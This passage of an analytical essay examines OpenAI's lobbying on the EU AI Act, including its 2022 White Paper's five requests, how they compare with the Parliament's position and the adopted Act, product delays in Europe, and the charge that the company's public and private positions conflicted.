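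A threat to delay a product is far more believable than a threat to leave, because OpenAI would lose all its European customers by leaving but only the early sales of one new feature by delaying it. A delay also does less harm to users, who wait some weeks for the newest tool but keep the one they work with.

OpenAI had already held back products. Its Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT, reached the EU on 22 October 2024, about four weeks after paying subscribers elsewhere got it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024). OpenAI denied that the AI Act was the reason and cited "additional external reviews" that some places require, TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Advanced Voice mode is unavailable in the EU* (2024) reports. When OpenAI released the video generator Sora in the United States but not in Europe that December, Altman wrote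 that the delay was to "comply with regulation", according to The Hindu's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain*. Sora arrived in the EU early in 2025. Both products were also late in Britain, where the AI Act does not apply, so the Act cannot be the whole explanation.

Altman's warning about access had a basis, though mostly in data protection law that predates ChatGPT. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The study tentatively attributes 56 of its 68 cases of delay or non-release mainly to regulation, above all to data protection rules, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. It relies on public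 sources, often the companies' own explanations, and ends before the European Commission could enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose AI.

The same study found no publicly released model that the companies delayed or withheld from the EU in the first five months of 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reported that in June US authorities, citing national security, forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models. Europeans lost access, though no EU rule was involved. The EU has also widened access by making Meta open WhatsApp to rival chatbots. As a result, since 13 July 2026 people in the European Economic Area have been able to use ChatGPT inside WhatsApp, which OpenAI offers nowhere else, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* (2026).

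## What OpenAI asked for in private and what the law became

TIME used freedom-of-information requests to obtain documents from the Commission about OpenAI's contacts with EU officials, and published them on 20 June 2023, six days after the Parliament adopted its position. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had repeatedly argued in 2022 against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk.

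The contacts began in June 2022, when three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that "more systems, by default, would be categorized as high-risk". A Commission source told Perrigo that officials thought OpenAI feared "overregulation", which was Altman's complaint in London eleven months later. The employees did not say what rules they would prefer, but OpenAI did that September in a seven-page White Paper sent to Commission and Council officials.

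On 31 March 2023, the day after Italy's data protection authority issued its order against ChatGPT, OpenAI demonstrated the chatbot's safety features to the Commission. An employee said that "learning by operating" "is of great importance". OpenAI uses the phrase to mean releasing a model and adjusting it as the public uses it. OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct the model to refuse some requests, such as explaining how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that users could get around such refusals, and Altman conceded in Paris, two months after the demonstration, that OpenAI could not rule this out.

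In TIME, Perrigo calls the Parliament's June 2023 text the "final text" of the law, although he also mentions the negotiations to come. This can mislead readers, because the text was the Parliament's negotiating position. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary records that the plenary sent the matter back to committee for talks with the other institutions. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed the resulting compromise on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May. The law appeared in the Official Journal that July as Regulation 2024/1689.

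Perrigo also writes that OpenAI opposed an amendment covering "generative AI systems such as ChatGPT". But the White Paper predates ChatGPT by about two months. The products it names are GPT-3, the image generator DALL·E and the code generator Codex. The copy that TIME published carries a Commission stamp of 11 May 2023, which can make the paper look newer than it is.

### The five requests

In the White Paper, OpenAI praised the EU for attempting a comprehensive law and agreed that software that makes hiring decisions should count as high-risk. It then asked for five changes. The table compares these requests with the June 2023 amendments (European Parliament, 2024) and with the Act as adopted.

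| OpenAI's request | Its reason | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose providers that exclude high-risk uses, assess misuse and mitigate it | The draft discouraged providers from looking for misuse | No such exemption; separate duties for foundation models | No such exemption; separate duties for general-purpose models |
| Drop the high-risk entry for text that could pass as human and for realistic fake audio or video; rely on labelling | GPT-3 and DALL·E would be high-risk merely because they *could* produce such content | No such entry | No such entry; Article 50 requires labelling |
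| Spare safety updates a new conformity assessment | Delay would keep systems less safe | Spares changes foreseen or planned in the provider's initial risk assessment | Spares changes foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment (Article 3) |
| Narrow the hiring and education entries in Annex III | Drafting job descriptions or exam questions carries little risk | High-risk only if the system poses a significant risk of harm; some entries wider | Exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, but never for profiling |
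| Let the Commission remove entries from Annex III | The list should keep up with the technology | Yes | Yes, if overall protection does not fall (Article 7) |

OpenAI had the least success with its first request. The Council's draft of June 2022 exempted a general-purpose provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI believed it already qualified but objected to this proviso because a provider that studied misuse would find reasons to expect it and lose the exemption, which it could have kept by not looking. This was a good argument, but OpenAI's proposed replacement was also weak. It would have exempted any provider that assessed misuse periodically and took "reasonable mitigation measures", with no outside check on what was reasonable.

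The Council kept the proviso in its December 2022 text and added that the exclusion must be in good faith and that providers must act against misuse they detect. The adopted Act has no such exemption. Under Article 25, anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the high-risk duties. The article does keep a small part of OpenAI's idea, because a company that has clearly ruled out such a change does not have to give its documentation to whoever makes the change.

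The second request concerned an entry that the Parliament's two lead committees had proposed for the high-risk list in April 2022, covering text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". Any fluent text generator can produce such text, so OpenAI's fear of becoming high-risk by default was justified. The company suggested relying on the draft's transparency article instead, amended if necessary, and mentioned watermarking as one method. Lawmakers dropped the entry but strengthened the labelling rules. The Commission's 2021 draft had required disclosure of deepfakes and of the fact that a person was dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the adopted Act also makes providers mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, a duty OpenAI had itself suggested.

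OpenAI's third request concerned conformity assessments, which establish whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under the 2021 draft, a provider needed a new assessment after any change that "affects the compliance" of the system. OpenAI gave the example of hate speech, where a provider may have to update its system quickly as new social movements emerge. It wanted to exempt safety changes that it did not expect to harm anyone, and offered to roll back any that did. Lawmakers instead exempted planned changes. This may help a provider that plans regular filter updates, but an urgent fix for an unforeseen flaw, where delay would do the most harm, may still need a new assessment.

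Perrigo describes this as a potentially lengthy assessment by EU officials, which overstates the burden because providers carry out the assessment themselves for most uses in Annex III. OpenAI also admitted in a footnote that the rule might not affect it as a general-purpose provider, only the applications that it or its customers built.

In its request about removing entries, OpenAI "welcomed" an amendment that the Czech presidency of the Council had already proposed in July 2022. In the same paragraph, it supported a faster procedure for *adding* high-risk uses, which is hard to describe as watering down the law.

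### A tool that drafts job advertisements

OpenAI argued that the hiring entry was too broad, citing a customer that used GPT-3 to help people write and edit job descriptions. This example is a good test of how much the wording changed.

The Commission's 2021 proposal automatically classified systems for "recruitment or selection of natural persons, notably for advertising vacancies" as high-risk. This arguably included tools that draft job advertisements, in which case their providers would have had to set up risk management, human oversight and the other safeguards required for high-risk systems. OpenAI's proposed wording left out advertising and covered only systems "intended to make decisions" about people's suitability for work, so it would have excluded these tools.

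The Parliament replaced "advertising vacancies" with "placing targeted job advertisements". Writing an advertisement is different from choosing who sees it, so the drafting tool was probably outside this version too. If the tool did fall within the hiring category, its provider could still have argued that it posed no significant risk of harm. The provider would then have had to notify the authorities, who had three months to object, and would have risked a fine if it launched a misclassified system before that period ended.

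The adopted entry covers recruitment and selection, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", as Simmons & Simmons' *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk* (2026) quotes it. "In particular" introduces examples, which leaves some room to argue that drafting counts as recruitment. The provider could then turn to the exemption in Article 6(3), whose original text is in the European Commission's *Article 6*. It applies to a system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

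- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment.

Polishing a recruiter's own draft easily fits the second description. Whether writing the first draft qualifies is less clear, since it would have to count as a procedural or preparatory task. The provider must record its reasoning and register the system. It cannot use the exemption if the tool profiles people, for example by using personal data to rewrite the advertisement for each reader. A July 2026 amendment has since changed some of the article's wording.

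The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026 and published a draft on 19 May. Its hiring examples, in the European Commission's *Employment*, include a tool that targets job advertisements at particular social media users, which is high-risk, and a tool that only flags discriminatory wording in advertisements, which falls outside the entry. None deals specifically with drafting. The drafting tool is closer to the wording checker, because neither is meant to select people, so it most likely falls outside the entry too, as OpenAI wanted.

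OpenAI's main reason for that result was that a person reviews and finalises the text. Under the draft guidelines, however, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Software that ranks applicants stays high-risk even if a recruiter can override it, and the drafting tool avoids that classification because of its task rather than the human review.

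OpenAI's other example was a tool that generates exam questions for a teacher to edit. The closest case in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* is a tool that generates questions for educators assessing whether a student is ready for a course. The Commission places this tool within the education entry but exempts it because its task is preparatory. That is less than OpenAI asked for, since a provider relying on the exemption must still document and register its system.

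### How much the lobbying achieved

Perrigo reports that the entry on human-like text had disappeared, then quotes Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, who told TIME, "They got what they asked for," which is true of that entry. He also writes that the lobbying as a whole appeared to have succeeded, because the Parliament's text no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, told him that the new exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

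The outcome matches much of what OpenAI wanted, but larger organisations wanted the same things. Microsoft and Google had argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. On 27 September 2022, BSA, a software trade association, led a joint statement by ten associations that urged the EU to reject proposals to include general-purpose AI in the Act (BSA, 2022). That went further than anything in OpenAI's White Paper. In October the US government argued in an informal paper that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" (quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers*, 2022). Boine and Rolnick, who wanted strict rules, later raised much the same technical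 objection. Lawmakers could have found this objection convincing without reading OpenAI's paper.

It is also unclear whether the White Paper led to OpenAI's clearest success, the omission of the entry on human-like text. The paper's known recipients were the Commission and the Council, but the Parliament's committees proposed the entry and the Parliament left it out. MEPs may have seen the paper or heard the argument from OpenAI directly, but TIME's documents came from the Commission and do not show that either happened.

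The law's wording offers little more support for the idea that OpenAI shaped it. OpenAI asked for a focus on uses with a "material impact" on people's opportunities, and the adopted exemption refers to "materially influencing" decisions. But such language is common in law, and in June 2023 the Parliament used it to widen the list of high-risk uses. OpenAI had suggested covering systems that "make decisions" on promotion and dismissal, and the Parliament extended this to systems that "make or materially influence" those decisions.

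Whether the law became weaker also depends on the starting point. OpenAI gained a great deal compared with the Council's draft of June 2022, which would have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. However, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the Commission's original proposal had asked suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the companies using them. OpenAI ended up with more duties than that, because the Parliament added Article 28b and the adopted Act kept a lighter set. Tudorache's prediction that lawmakers would not dilute the law was right about the Parliament's text on this point. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the separate category for foundation models, so it did not resist every new obligation.

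OpenAI probably had some influence, most plausibly on the hiring and education rules, where it supplied concrete examples of harmless uses. But it was one participant in a campaign that included two of the world's largest companies and the US government. Drafting records from the Parliament and the Council could show who proposed each change. Without them, "they got what they asked for" describes the result but doesn't show how much OpenAI contributed to it.

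### The charge of double-dealing

Perrigo's story had much of its impact because Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation on his world tour. Leufer summed up the White Paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when lawmakers proposed making them a legal minimum. Chander said the company, like others in the industry, talked about public benefit to hide its financial interest in weaker rules.

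Leufer's criticism fits the first request best. OpenAI listed its precautions, called them "industry-leading" and asked for an exemption that rested largely on such precautions. But it proposed to make misuse assessments and mitigation legal conditions of that exemption, and it accepted labelling as a legal duty. The high-risk regime required much more than OpenAI's existing practice and was written for products with a defined purpose, so a company could sincerely follow its own safety rules and still object to it. As for Chander's charge, OpenAI clearly stood to gain from lighter rules, but its point about job advertisements is sound whatever its motive.

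OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022, and that it had described its approach to deploying systems like GPT-3 and commented on the draft at the time. It said it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI tools. It is plausible that policymakers asked for its views, since the Commission source had complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". But the reply explains why OpenAI wrote the paper without addressing whether its public and private positions agreed.

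OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," eight months before Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for the most capable AI. The two positions are consistent, because a licensing threshold could be set high enough to exclude GPT-3, and few people in 2022 thought that model dangerous enough to need a licence.

The White Paper's first request is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony. OpenAI asked for an exemption for providers of general-purpose systems, with no upper limit on capability. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and sent the White Paper a month later without mentioning GPT-4. The exemption would have covered GPT-4 and any later model whose provider met the three conditions. If OpenAI already believed that the most powerful models needed a licence, it could have said so in Brussels too, for instance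 by proposing a capability limit above which the exemption lapsed. OpenAI's public and private positions were therefore compatible on GPT-3, but its European paper omitted the part of Altman's later message that would have burdened the company most.

### After June 2023

TIME's documents end with the demonstration of March 2023, and there is much less evidence of what OpenAI itself asked for afterwards. On 29 September 2023, during the final negotiations, around 15 industry associations urged the Parliament and the Council to focus on high-risk uses and avoid strict requirements for general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). BSA was again among them. Their letter repeats the main argument of 2022, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's own position that autumn because it came from associations.

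On 8 July 2026 the Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify how the Act is put into practice. OpenAI's part in this effort is known mainly from public statements such as its *EU Economic Blueprint*. In it, OpenAI welcomed easier deadlines, but that does not show that it had asked for them or influenced the amending law.
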